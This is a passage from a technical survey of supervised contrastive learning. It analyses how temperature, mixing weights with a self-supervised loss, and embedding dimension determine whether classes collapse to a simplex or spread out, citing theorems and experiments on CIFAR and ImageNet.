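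Soft SupCon also helps explain why the temperature doesn't matter in plain SupCon. With balanced classes, the averaging argument from the previous section leaves one cosine within classes and one between them. If g is the gap between the two, the Soft SupCon loss is

log[(M − 1) + (K − 1)M·exp(−g/τ)] + w·g/τ

where w is the fraction of an anchor's total weight that falls on other classes. The first term is the SupCon bound, which always falls as the gap widens. The second term is a charge for widening it, and the two balance at g = τ·log(1/ε). But no arrangement has a gap larger than K/(K − 1). Above τ*, the balance point is out of reach, so the best available choice is the largest possible gap, which is the regular simplex. As ε goes to 0, log(1/ε) grows without limit and τ* goes to 0. Every temperature is then above τ*, and the optimum is the simplex at all of them.

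Soft SupCon behaves like SupCon at ordinary temperatures only if the weight ε is very small. With ten classes and τ = 0.1, the simplex is optimal only if ε is below about 0.000015, and even ε = 0.001 gives a different-class cosine of 0.31. The weight ε = 1/e is not small, since with ten large classes it puts 77% of an anchor's total weight on other classes.

*X-Sample Contrastive Loss* (2024) uses graded weights instead of a single ε. It weights each pair of images by the exponential of their caption similarity divided by a separate temperature τₛ. On ImageNet, where the caption comes from the class, the method becomes SupCon as τₛ goes to 0. Of the values tried, τₛ = 0.1 worked best, and training became unstable when τₛ was high.

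Vock and colleagues work out the optimum for this loss too. If τ is at most τₛ, the captions' vectors have fewer dimensions than the embeddings, and there are again more than 2d + 4 points, then

cosine of embeddings = 1 − τ/τₛ + (τ/τₛ)·(cosine of captions)

The ratio of the two temperatures determines the geometry. For example, if two captions have cosine 0.5, their images should have cosine 0.5 when the temperatures are equal and 0.75 when τₛ is twice τ.

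### What temperature sweeps measure

Networks trained at different temperatures still reach different accuracy. Khosla and colleagues found that the best temperature improved SupCon by nearly 3%, and that τ = 0.1 was best for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They describe two competing effects. A higher temperature gives smaller gradients, which makes optimization easier and allows larger learning rates. A lower temperature puts more weight on hard examples, meaning positives far from the anchor and negatives close to it, which tends to improve the result.

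*Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) tests SupCon on ImageNet at temperatures from τ = 0.02 to 0.14. Accuracy peaked at 78.8% at τ = 0.10 and was about two points lower at 0.14. Both experiments used SupCon itself, but they provide little evidence about the simplex theorem because they report only classification accuracy. A simplex for ImageNet's 1,000 classes also doesn't fit in the usual 128 dimensions.

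Koromilas and colleagues found that the best temperature falls as the number of classes rises. They trained an 18-layer network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at eleven temperatures from 0.07 to 1.0. They did not use SupCon for this sweep, however. Their three losses compare images with one learned vector per class instead of with other images. For one of these losses, called NTCE, the results at a batch size of 512 were:

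| Dataset | Best τ | Accuracy at best τ | Accuracy at τ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 94.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 72.9% | 28.2% |

Koromilas and colleagues recommend temperatures of 0.1 to 0.2 for small and medium numbers of classes, and 0.07 to 0.1 for larger numbers.

The formulas above suggest a possible reason. At τ = 0.2, negatives make up about 3% of the denominator at the optimal SupCon arrangement for ten classes, but 39% for a hundred. With more classes, the loss therefore needs a lower temperature to distinguish clearly between an anchor's own class and the rest. This is only a guess, because it extends a calculation about SupCon to other losses.

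Koromilas and colleagues prove that, for all three losses, the optimum is the collapsed simplex at any temperature if classes are balanced and d is at least K. Yet changing the temperature alone lowered NTCE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 45 points. They write that their theorems describe the geometry of the minimum, not the process of reaching it.

In a third sweep, Thayani (2026, *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*) measured geometry as well as accuracy. Thayani used distillation, training a small network with about two million weights to imitate a much larger one. The loss was the cosine distance between the two networks' outputs plus half the SupCon loss. Thayani trained on CIFAR-100 at six temperatures with three random seeds each, and measured accuracy with a linear classifier on the small network's output.

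The geometric measure was effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary substantially. It is 99 for a collapsed simplex of 100 classes.

| τ | Effective rank | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 24.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.2 | 29.2% |
| 0.7 | 26.2 | 31.7% |
| 1.0 | 31.8 | 33.9% |

In Thayani's interpretation, SupCon at low temperature squeezes the 100 classes into too few dimensions. That may have happened in these networks, but it can't be a property of the SupCon minimum, which has rank 99 at every temperature in the table if the embedding has enough dimensions.

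Raising τ also weakens SupCon relative to the distillation term, so the trend could show the network moving back towards its result without SupCon. With 100 classes, moving from all points coinciding to the simplex lowers the SupCon loss by 4.6 at τ = 0.05, but by only 1.0 at τ = 1.0. The network trained on cosine distance alone had an effective rank of 54.5 and an accuracy of 40.7%, both higher than at any temperature with SupCon added.

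The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate experiment on network size, Thayani trained the same network at τ = 0.1 and got 28.4% accuracy instead of 25.8%, a larger difference than the spread between seeds would suggest.

Theory and experiment also differ for the self-supervised loss. Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, argue that temperature doesn't change the target that training converges to. Their target is a set of shares of the denominator, not a set of cosines. In Soft SupCon too, the optimal shares are the same at every temperature up to τ*, but the cosines that produce them change with τ. When Cheng and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic graphs from three classes, the similarity between classes rose with temperature, whereas in Soft SupCon the optimal cosine between classes falls as τ rises. They trained for at most 300 epochs,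 so some of the difference may come from runs that had not converged.

None of these sweeps tests whether the minimum of SupCon depends on τ. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the network has reached the minimum, and τ affects both the path the network takes and how fast it moves. Graf and colleagues note that τ "crucially influences" the optimization and needs tuning. Test accuracy is an even less direct measure of the minimum, because it depends on new images and usually on the output of an earlier layer.

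A direct test would minimize SupCon over free points at several temperatures and compare the final cosines. The simulations by Vock and colleagues come closest, although they ran SupCon only at τ = 0.1. They used the full set of points at every step, for up to 20,000 steps, with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient. The rescaling should help at low temperature, where the losses of a ten-class simplex and an orthogonal frame differ by only about 0.0003.

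## When do several views keep a class from collapsing?

Plain SupCon collapses every class, however many views each photograph has, because it gives all of an anchor's positives the same weight. Extra views can keep a class spread out only if the loss puts more weight on other views of the anchor's own photograph than on the other members of its class. A common way to do this is to add some of the self-supervised loss to the supervised one, and Lee and colleagues worked out how much is enough to prevent collapse.

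### A loss that favours the anchor's own example

Their loss is a weighted average:

L = (1 − α)·(supervised loss) + α·(self-supervised loss)

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. In the supervised part, an anchor's positives are the (n − 1)V views of other examples in its class. In the self-supervised part, its positives are the V views of its own example. Lee and colleagues include the anchor among these V views, so each point is one of its own positives, whereas the loss of Khosla and colleagues excludes the anchor.

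Both parts have the same denominator, so an anchor's loss is

ℓᵢ = log Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) − Σₚ wₚ·(zᵢ·zₚ)/τ

The weight wₚ is α/V for each view of the anchor's own example and (1 − α)/((n − 1)V) for every other point in the anchor's class. The weights add up to 1 and are all equal when α = 1/n. At that value, the loss is SupCon with the anchor added to its positives, and classes collapse.

The matching argument from Soft SupCon shows what happens above 1/n. An anchor's loss is lowest when each point's share of the denominator equals its weight. If the other classes are so far away that their shares are negligible, a view of the anchor's own example should have α(n − 1)/(1 − α) times the share of a view of another example in the class. Taking logarithms,

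(cosine within an example) − (cosine between examples of a class) ≈ τ·log[α(n − 1)/(1 − α)]

The right-hand side is zero at α = 1/n and positive above it. With n = 200 examples per class, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it is 0.53, so the embeddings of two different cats should have a cosine of about 0.47.

By the squared-length inequality, a class that spreads out must also be closer to the other classes, which raises the loss. So α must exceed 1/n to keep a class from collapsing, but that is not sufficient.

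### One family of arrangements

Lee and colleagues describe every possible optimum with a single number δ between 0 and 1. For a given δ, the cosines are:

- 1 between views of the same example,
- 1 − δ²·Kn/(Kn − 1) between different examples of the same class,
- −1/(K − 1) + δ²·K(n − 1)/((K − 1)(Kn − 1)) between examples of different classes.

At δ = 0, each class collapses to one corner of the K-point simplex. At δ = 1, the last two cosines both equal −1/(Kn − 1), so all Kn examples sit at the corners of one large simplex, and the arrangement does not depend on which examples share a class. With two cats and two dogs, the cats sit at one end of a diameter and the dogs at the other when δ = 0, and the four animals sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron when δ = 1.

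They prove that if d is at least Kn − 1, every arrangement that minimizes the mixed loss belongs to this family, and only one value of δ is optimal. The proof extends the one for plain SupCon by applying Jensen's inequality to three groups of cosines instead of two: the anchor's cosines with its own example, with the rest of its class and with other classes. The squared-length inequality then limits how low the average cosine with other classes can go. The resulting lower bound depends on the arrangement only through the average squared distance between examples of the same class. For every possible value of that distance, some member of the family reaches the bound, so only δ remains to be chosen.

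Reaching the bound also requires the average of an example's V embeddings to have length 1, which is possible only if they all coincide. Views of one example therefore share a point at every α and τ. The number of views adds a constant, log V, to the loss and does not affect where the points go. The theorem also covers V = 1, because each point counts as its own positive. In that case, the self-supervised part only pushes examples apart.

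### The threshold

Let x be 1 minus the cosine between two examples of the same class, so x = 0 means collapse. Apart from a constant, the loss of a member of the family is

log[1 + (n − 1)·exp(−x/τ) + (K − 1)n·exp(−g/τ)] + (1 − α)·x/τ

where g = K/(K − 1) − x(n − 1)/((K − 1)n) is 1 minus the cosine between classes. Increasing x has three effects. It shrinks the second term in the logarithm, because the anchor's classmates move away. It raises the third term, because the classes move closer together. And it raises the last term, which is the supervised part's pull.

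Classes avoid collapse if the loss falls as x moves up from zero. Let N be the negatives' share of the denominator when the classes have collapsed. Setting the slope at x = 0 below zero gives

α > 1/n + (1 − 1/n)·(K/(K − 1))·N

For large classes, then, the mixing weight must exceed the negatives' share by a factor of K/(K − 1). Substituting the value of N at the simplex gives the exact threshold of Lee and colleagues, rearranged slightly:

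α > 1/n + (1 − 1/n)·K / [K − 1 + exp(K/((K − 1)τ))]

The condition is necessary and sufficient. Solving it for the temperature instead, for any α above 1/n, gives

τ < K / ((K − 1)·log[(Kn − 1 − α(K − 1)n)/(αn − 1)])

As n grows, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 1 + K(1 − α)/α. The table gives the temperature below which large classes avoid collapse.

| Classes | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
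| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.21 |

At α = 0.5 the limit is close to 1/log K. Lee and colleagues conclude that the usual τ = 0.1 prevents collapse unless there are more than about e¹⁰, or 22,000, classes. Their convention about the anchor hardly matters for large classes, since leaving the anchor out of both sums gives the same limiting threshold if the views of each example coincide.

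Temperature affects this optimum, though not that of plain SupCon. At a low temperature, the negatives' share at the simplex is tiny, and SupCon then barely penalizes a class whose points are all equally far apart, as the last section showed. A small amount of self-supervised loss is therefore enough to spread the class out. With ten large classes, α must exceed 0.549 to spread them out at τ = 0.5, but only 0.00015 at τ = 0.1.

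### How far apart do the examples end up?

Lee and colleagues measure spread by the within-class variance, the average squared distance between a class's points and their mean. At the optimum it equals x(n − 1)/n. The within-class and between-class variances sum to 1, so any spread within classes reduces the separation between them.

The table shows the within-class variance that minimizes the loss for ten classes at α = 0.5.

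| τ | n = 10 | n = 200 | Unlimited n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a finite number of examples, the variance first rises with temperature and then falls. At low temperatures the matching formula applies, and the spread is proportional to τ. At higher temperatures the negatives take up more of the denominator, which squeezes each class together. A very low temperature therefore guarantees that classes don't fully collapse, but the spread may be small.

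To test the predictions, Lee and colleagues first optimized free points directly. They used ten classes of ten examples with two views each, in 100 dimensions, and ran Adam for 1,000 epochs at many combinations of α and τ. The measured variances closely matched the predicted ones. They still matched in 50 dimensions, where the theorem doesn't apply because the large simplex on 100 examples needs at least 99 dimensions.

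Next, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with batches containing 10, 50 or 200 images of each class. They used these counts as n in the formulas, since an anchor is only compared with points in its own batch. Again the variance of the network's embeddings followed the predicted curves, both as α varied at τ = 0.1 and as τ varied at α = 0.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee this match, because a network's embeddings are not free points and the large simplex for 2,000 images would need 1,999 dimensions, while the projection network provided only 128. The formulas probably still fit because random scatter in 128 dimensions already makes the distances within a class fairly equal.

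### Does avoiding collapse help on new tasks?

Lee and colleagues measured most directly how collapse affects later tasks. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at τ = 0.1. They then discarded the projection network, fitted linear classifiers to the encoder's output on 11 other image datasets, and averaged the accuracies.

| α | Within-class variance | Mean transfer accuracy |
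| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

The variance barely changes until α reaches 0.4, which fits the condition α > 1/n. Each batch of 256 images held between two and three per class on average, so 1/n was about 0.39.

The best mixture beat the purely supervised loss by about one point, while dropping the labels lowered the score by five. Lee and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without error bars, so the one-point gain is less certain than the five-point drop. The best α also varied by task. On Food-101, a dataset of dishes, accuracy rose from 57.98% at α = 0 to 62.72% at α = 0.8. In object detection, the best score was 53.27 at α = 0.2, against 53.21 at α = 0. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did worst on CIFAR-100 when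 their classes had collapsed and best when the within-class variance was between roughly 0.4 and 0.8.

Collapse does much more damage when the new task is to tell apart subclasses of a training class. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, call this coarse-to-fine transfer. They prove that if SupCon collapses a class, a classifier that compares each new image with the average embedding of each subclass fails almost surely as the amount of data grows. Both averages are then nearly the same point, so the classifier has nothing to go on. (They count a prediction as a failure unless it favours the right subclass by some fixed factor.)

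They trained networks on coarse labels, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10, and then fitted a linear classifier to predict the original fine classes.

| Dataset | Coarse → fine classes | Self-supervised | SupCon | SupCon + self-supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 → 10 | 77.6% | 51.8% | 77.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | 2 → 10 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 → 100 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 55.7% |
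| TinyImageNet | 67 → 200 | 44.9% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

With two coarse classes on CIFAR-10, training with SupCon led to a drop of nearly 26 points, and adding a self-supervised term recovered all of it. With 20 coarse classes on CIFAR-100, the drop was only about four points, and the added term recovered none of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network collapses its classes more easily when there are fewer of them, so spread matters more with few classes.

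### Spread alone doesn't preserve subclasses

The theoretical optimum doesn't explain these gains by itself. In Lee and colleagues' family, any two examples of a class are equally far apart, so two Siamese cats are no closer than a Siamese and a tabby. Swapping two cats' embeddings leaves the loss unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove the same property for their loss and call it class-fixing permutation invariance. If embeddings are free points, grouping the Siamese cats together doesn't lower the loss.

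Whatever groups images of the same subclass has to come from the network or the data. Chen and colleagues prove that a network that maps similar images to nearby points will keep subclasses together, but they found that modern deep networks satisfy this condition poorly. Random alterations such as cropping allow a weaker condition that is easier to meet. If the encoder gives an image and its altered copies the same embedding, and gives similar copies similar embeddings, two images whose copies look alike end up close together. When Chen and colleagues removed the alterations, accuracy on the fine classes dropped by 35.4 points.

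The weight on the views determines how much a class spreads out. Their content also influences which members of the class end up near each other, an effect that free-embedding theory cannot represent.

### A repulsive term for one class at a time

Chen and colleagues' loss is also a sum with weights 1 − α and α, but its denominators differ from those in Lee and colleagues' loss. In the supervised part, each denominator contains one positive and all the negatives. In the second part, which they call class-conditional InfoNCE, the positive is an altered copy of the anchor and the denominator contains only other members of the anchor's class. This term therefore spreads out each class without also pushing classes apart.

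They did not find the optimum of the combined loss. For two classes, they instead compared three kinds of arrangement: total collapse, points spread evenly over the whole sphere regardless of class, and a third in which each class splits into two points at an angle θ on either side of its simplex corner. The best angle of the third kind satisfies

sin²θ = (τ/2)·log[(3α − 1)/(3 − 3α)]

This is zero at α = 2/3 and positive above it. For α between 2/3 and an upper limit that depends on τ and d, the split arrangement has a lower loss than the other two, so neither of those is optimal. Chen and colleagues also analyze three classes.

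The upper limit can be very close to 2/3. At τ = 0.1 in 128 dimensions it is about 0.68, and even at that limit the two halves of a class are only about 7 degrees apart. A simple calculation suggests why. With very large classes, enough dimensions, and equal cosines between all pairs of examples in a class, as in Lee and colleagues' family, the combined loss is linear in x. Collapse is best below α = K/(2K − 1), which is 2/3 for two classes and about 1/2 for many. Above that value, the best choice within the family is complete spread, where examples from the same class are no closer than examples from different classes. Under Lee and colleagues' mixed loss, by contrast, the optimum moves gradually as α increases. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, classes similarly collapse at low α, spread out over a small range of α, and then dissolve into an even distribution.

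Lee and colleagues object to the class-conditional term for a related reason. They prove that one of its minimizers has a cosine of −1/(n − 1) between examples of the same class and 0 between examples of different classes, which would put cats closer to dogs than to other cats. The result has limited force because it concerns that term alone. The term ignores the positions of classes relative to one another, so many other arrangements minimize it too. The two cosines also differ by only 0.005 with 200 examples per class. The supervised part of the full loss penalizes such an arrangement, although the calculation above suggests that this doesn't help once α is too large.

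The two methods performed almost identically in Lee and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-100. With α = 0.5 for both, mean transfer accuracy was 69.06% for their mixed loss, 68.84% for Chen and colleagues' loss and 68.37% for the original SupCon.

### Training can merge subclasses too

These results describe the minimum of a loss, but gradient descent can also merge subclasses when the loss does not require it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) showed that the bias of gradient descent can collapse the embeddings of subclasses together and suppress harder features relevant to the class. In its subtitle, the paper attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple solutions. For example, a network might separate cats from dogs by ear shape and never learn the coat patterns that distinguish breeds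 of cat.

The analysis covers the spectral contrastive loss, which uses squared similarities instead of logarithms and exponentials. Lee and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use this loss. If the effect carries over to SupCon, choosing α above the threshold would remove only one of the two causes of merged subclasses.

### The case without labels

At α = 1 the loss uses no labels, and its optimum spreads all examples equally. Yet networks trained this way often group images by class. Luthra and colleagues offer an explanation based on their negatives-only loss, described earlier, whose minimum is the collapsed simplex.

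They compare it with a self-supervised loss that differs only in its denominator, which contains every other image instead of only images from other classes. If there are many classes, few of those extra images share the anchor's class, so removing them should change little. For balanced classes they prove that, for any encoder,

0 ≤ (self-supervised loss) − (negatives-only loss) ≤ log[1 + e²/(K − 1)]

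The factor e² is the largest possible ratio between the exponentials of two cosines, e¹/e⁻¹. The formula has no temperature, which amounts to setting τ = 1. At other temperatures the same argument gives e^(2/τ), which is much larger when τ is small.

| Classes | Bound at τ = 1 | Bound at τ = 0.5 | Bound at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
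| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.053 | 13.1 |

At τ = 0.1 the bound is almost uninformative. It covers the worst case, in which the other samples in an anchor's class coincide with it and all other classes are at the opposite end of the sphere, so the actual gap can be much smaller. Luthra and colleagues found that the gap shrank as they added classes and stayed below their bound throughout training.

### Close losses can have very different minima

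Two losses can be nearly equal and still be minimized by very different arrangements if both are nearly flat. With 100 large classes at τ = 1, and enough dimensions for any arrangement, the negatives-only loss is lowest when the classes collapse to a simplex, and the self-supervised loss is lowest when all the images spread out equally. Moving from equally spread images to collapsed classes raises the self-supervised loss by only 0.007, and moving back raises the negatives-only loss by only 0.010. For comparison, each loss is about 1 higher when all points coincide than at its minimum. Both increases are well below the bound of 0.072, so the bound can't show which arrangement a network is near.

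The bound also holds for any labelling with classes of the same size, including a random one. If a small gap forced the embeddings towards collapse, they would have to collapse by every such labelling at once, which is impossible. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the self-supervised loss cannot produce full collapse, and that close loss values do not imply similar minimizers or similar representations. The grouping by true class must therefore depend on something that distinguishes the true labels from random ones, such as which images the network maps to similar embeddings after cropping and recolouring.

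Their experiments show partial grouping. With 100 labelled images per class, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average reached 57.3% on CIFAR-100 with the self-supervised loss and 70.8% with the negatives-only loss. To explain the first figure, they report that self-supervised training reduced the total variance within classes only modestly but cut the variance along the lines joining class averages by about a factor of ten. Variation in other directions has little effect on accuracy when there are enough labelled images to locate the averages, so classes can be easy to tell apart without collapsing.

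Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared embeddings rather than loss values. They trained pairs of networks, one with the self-supervised loss and one with the negatives-only loss, from the same starting weights and with the same batches and random alterations. They compared the networks' matrices of cosines using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for matrices with the same pattern. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the self-supervised network had a CKA of 0.87 with the negatives-only network and 0.043 with one trained on SupCon. The paired networks' weights diverged even while their embeddings remained similar. Alignment was higher with more classes and at higher temperatures, as their theory predicts.

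The negatives-only loss and SupCon have the same optimum, the collapsed simplex. But CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred matrices, so the two scores imply that the CKA between the negatives-only and SupCon networks was at most about 0.53. At least one of the networks was therefore still far from the optimum. During a normal training run, the forces a loss exerts on individual pairs seem to matter more than where its minimum lies. The negatives-only and self-supervised losses pull an anchor only towards its own example, whereas SupCon pulls it towards its whole class.

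Luthra, Mishra and Galanti also prove a lower bound on alignment during training by tracking the difference between the two matrices at each step. The bound contains the same factor e^(2/τ), about 485 million at τ = 0.1, and another that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They write that it can become vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training. In their experiments, alignment between the self-supervised and negatives-only networks declined when training continued far beyond 1,000 epochs, as would be expected if the two networks were slowly approaching different minima.

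## What replaces the simplex when there are too few dimensions?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the embedding space has enough dimensions for the simplex they predict. Training on ImageNet with the usual 128 dimensions breaks this assumption. So does face recognition, where a network may have to tell apart more than 85,000 people with 512 features, an example from *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023).

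A regular simplex with K vertices fits in d dimensions only if K is at most d + 1. The matrix of cosines between K points in d dimensions has rank at most d. For the simplex, this matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1/(K − 1) elsewhere. It sends the all-ones vector to zero and multiplies every vector orthogonal to the all-ones vector by K/(K − 1), so its rank is K − 1, and K − 1 can be at most d.

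In d dimensions, d + 1 class points can be placed so that every pair is more than 90 degrees apart. With one more class, at least one pair must be 90 degrees apart or closer. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classical bound of Rankin's. Up to 2d classes can keep every pair at least 90 degrees apart, and beyond that some pair must be closer. In 128 dimensions, for example, 129 classes can all be 90.4 degrees apart, 130 to 256 classes can keep every pair at 90 degrees or more, and 257 classes cannot.

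Graf and colleagues say the best arrangement is much harder to find when there are too few dimensions for a simplex. They compare the task to the Thomson problem of finding how equal electric charges settle on an ordinary sphere. Mathematicians have solved that problem only for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 charges.

### Do classes still collapse?

The collapse theorems described earlier do not cover this case, because they all require K to be at most d + 1. Jeong and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss that holds in any dimension. The bound depends only on the K class averages, and the loss equals it only if every class collapses.

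That bound cannot settle the question either, because the average of a spread-out class lies inside the sphere. Take ten classes in a plane at τ = 1. For each class, the bound depends on the sum of the exponentials of the dot products between its average and the other nine. This sum is 9.94 if the averages form a regular ten-sided polygon on the unit circle, but 9 if they all sit at the centre. The bound is therefore lower at the centre, but collapsed classes cannot have their averages there because those averages lie on the circle.

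For the full-batch loss, a short argument shows that classes collapse in any number of dimensions. We can make a collapsed copy of any arrangement by picking one member of each class at random and moving the rest of the class onto it. There are many possible copies, one for each set of picks.

Let Sᵢ be the sum of exp(cosine/τ) over the negatives of anchor i. In the original arrangement, Jensen's inequality for the positives and the fact that their average cosine is at most 1 give

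ℓᵢ ≥ log[(M − 1) + Sᵢ·exp(−1/τ)]

In the copies where point i is the pick for its class, each other class contributes M times the exponential for its own pick. Since the picks are random, the expected total over the other classes equals Sᵢ. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the anchor's expected loss in these copies is at most log[(M − 1) + Sᵢ·exp(−1/τ)].

After averaging over all anchors, the copies' mean loss is no higher than the original's, so at least one copy is no worse. If any two members of a class differ, the inequality for ℓᵢ is strict for those anchors, so some copy has a strictly lower loss. Every minimizer must therefore be collapsed. The argument holds at every temperature and doesn't require classes of equal size.

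### The problem that remains

Once the classes have collapsed, only the K class points are left to place. Write μ₁, …, μ_K for them. The SupCon loss becomes

L = log M − 1/τ + (average over classes y of) log[c + Σ over k ≠ y of exp(μ_y·μ_k/τ)]

with c = ((M − 1)/M)·exp(1/τ).

Ordinary cross-entropy gives nearly the same expression. Suppose a classifier has one weight vector per class, all weights and features have length 1, and the similarities are divided by τ. If every feature coincides with the weight of its own class, the cross-entropy is the same formula without the log M and with c = exp(1/τ). For a CIFAR-10 class with M = 10,000 points, the two values of c differ by 0.01%. With only two points per class, c for SupCon is half as large as for cross-entropy.

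Most of the published work on too few dimensions concerns cross-entropy, where the classifier can place its weights and features in different positions. A SupCon class has only one point, which serves as both. Cross-entropy results that compare only arrangements in which features and weights coincide therefore carry over to SupCon almost directly, but results about cross-entropy's full minimum need more care.

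### Low temperature: the closest classes decide

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies cross-entropy with unit-length features and weights as the temperature τ goes to 0. For a feature h of class k, the loss is log(1 + Σ exp((w_j − w_k)·h/τ)), where w_j is the weight vector of class j and the sum is over the other classes j. At a very low temperature, the term with the largest exponent dominates the sum, so the minimizers approach those of a simpler problem, minimizing the largest value of (w_j − w_k)·h over all features and all wrong classes.

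For fixed weights, the best feature for class k is the unit vector with the largest worst-case margin over the other classes. That margin equals the distance from w_k to the convex hull of the other weights, the smallest convex region that contains them. The weights must then make the smallest of these distances as large as possible, and Jiang and colleagues call an arrangement that does so a softmax code. They work out three cases:

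- If K is at most d + 1, the softmax code is the regular simplex, and each distance is K/(K − 1).
- If d = 2, the code is a regular polygon, with distance 1 − cos(360°/K). For ten classes this is 0.19.
- If K lies between d + 2 and 2d, the best distance is exactly 1. Some of the corners of a cross-polytope reach it. A cross-polytope has 2d corners, one at each end of every coordinate axis, like an octahedron in three dimensions.

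For SupCon, the reduced formula gives the low-temperature limit directly. Apart from the fixed term log(M − 1), each class contributes about

(M/(M − 1))·Σ exp(−(1 − cosine)/τ)

A pair of classes with cosine 0.3 adds e times as much as a pair with cosine 0.2 at τ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much at τ = 0.01. As τ shrinks, lowering the largest cosine therefore matters most, and the optimal class points approach a spherical code, the arrangement that makes the largest cosine as small as possible. Finding such codes is the Tammes problem, which has no known general solution.

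Cross-entropy tends to a softmax code and SupCon to a spherical code. A softmax code maximizes the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others, while a spherical code maximizes the smallest distance between any two points. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two kinds of code coincide when d = 2 or K is at most d + 1, and they conjecture that they always do. Alcala and colleagues have since proved the conjecture for K between d + 2 and 2d.

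Their proof for that range starts with the case where all cosines are at most 0. Every point other than a given point x then lies on or beyond the plane through the centre perpendicular to x, so the hull of the others is at distance at least 1 from x. The converse uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose hulls meet. When two points x and y have a positive cosine, there are two cases. If the hulls meet away from the centre, some point is closer than 1 to the hull of the rest. If they meet at the centre, the hull of the points other than x contains the segment from the centre to y, and part of that segment is closer than 1 to x.

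In the zero-temperature limit, the features of a class need not collapse if its point in the code is a rattler, meaning a point with more room than the code's smallest distance requires. Jiang and colleagues report rattlers in 31 of the 182 known solutions of the Tammes problem, excluding the cases d = 2 and K ≤ 2d, where none occur. For SupCon at any positive temperature, the collapse argument above rules out this exception, although a rattler's class point may have little effect on the loss.

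Jiang and colleagues also tested their prediction by training an 18-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with only 10 feature dimensions. At relatively small temperatures, the features of each class converged to their mean, the classifier weights converged to the class means, and the smallest distance from a weight to the convex hull of the others approached its maximum. Higher temperatures gave neither the predicted geometry nor good test accuracy. The network used cross-entropy with normalized features and weights, so this is indirect evidence for SupCon.

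### Between d + 2 and 2d classes

In this range, Alcala and colleagues describe every softmax code. There are often many, because the only requirement is that every two points be at least 90 degrees apart. An earlier classification of spherical codes, which they build on, shows that the points split into groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. At least K − d of the groups have one more point than their subspace has dimensions, and there may be one leftover group with as many points as dimensions.

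The smallest case with a real choice is six classes in four dimensions. Here are two of the possible codes:

- Four points form a regular tetrahedron in a three-dimensional subspace, and the other two sit at opposite ends of the remaining axis.
- Three points form an equilateral triangle in one plane, and the other three form a triangle in a second plane at right angles to the first.

Both are softmax codes with a largest cosine of 0, so they tie in the zero-temperature problem, but their losses differ at a positive temperature. The table gives the cross-entropy when features and weights coincide.

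| τ | Tetrahedron and opposite pair | Two triangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.000124 | 0.000137 |
| 0.5 | 0.40912 | 0.40918 |
| 1.0 | 0.9373 | 0.9361 |

The preference flips near τ = 0.51. For SupCon with large classes, the differences between the columns are the same.

The tetrahedron and pair are preferred at low temperature because they have 8 pairs of points at right angles, while the two triangles have 9. At τ = 0.1, a pair of points at 90 degrees adds e⁻¹⁰ to each of their two sums, and a pair at a wider angle adds much less. At high temperature the sizes of the negative cosines matter too, and much of the opposite pair's separation does little to lower the loss. That pair has a single cosine of −1, whereas each triangle spreads its repulsion over three cosines of −1/2.

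Alcala and colleagues prove more generally that, among softmax codes, the best ones at any positive temperature consist of K − d regular simplices in mutually orthogonal subspaces that together span the space. Below some threshold temperature, the best code has one simplex as large as possible, and the rest are pairs of opposite points. Above a second, higher threshold, the simplices are as equal in size as possible. Both thresholds depend on K.

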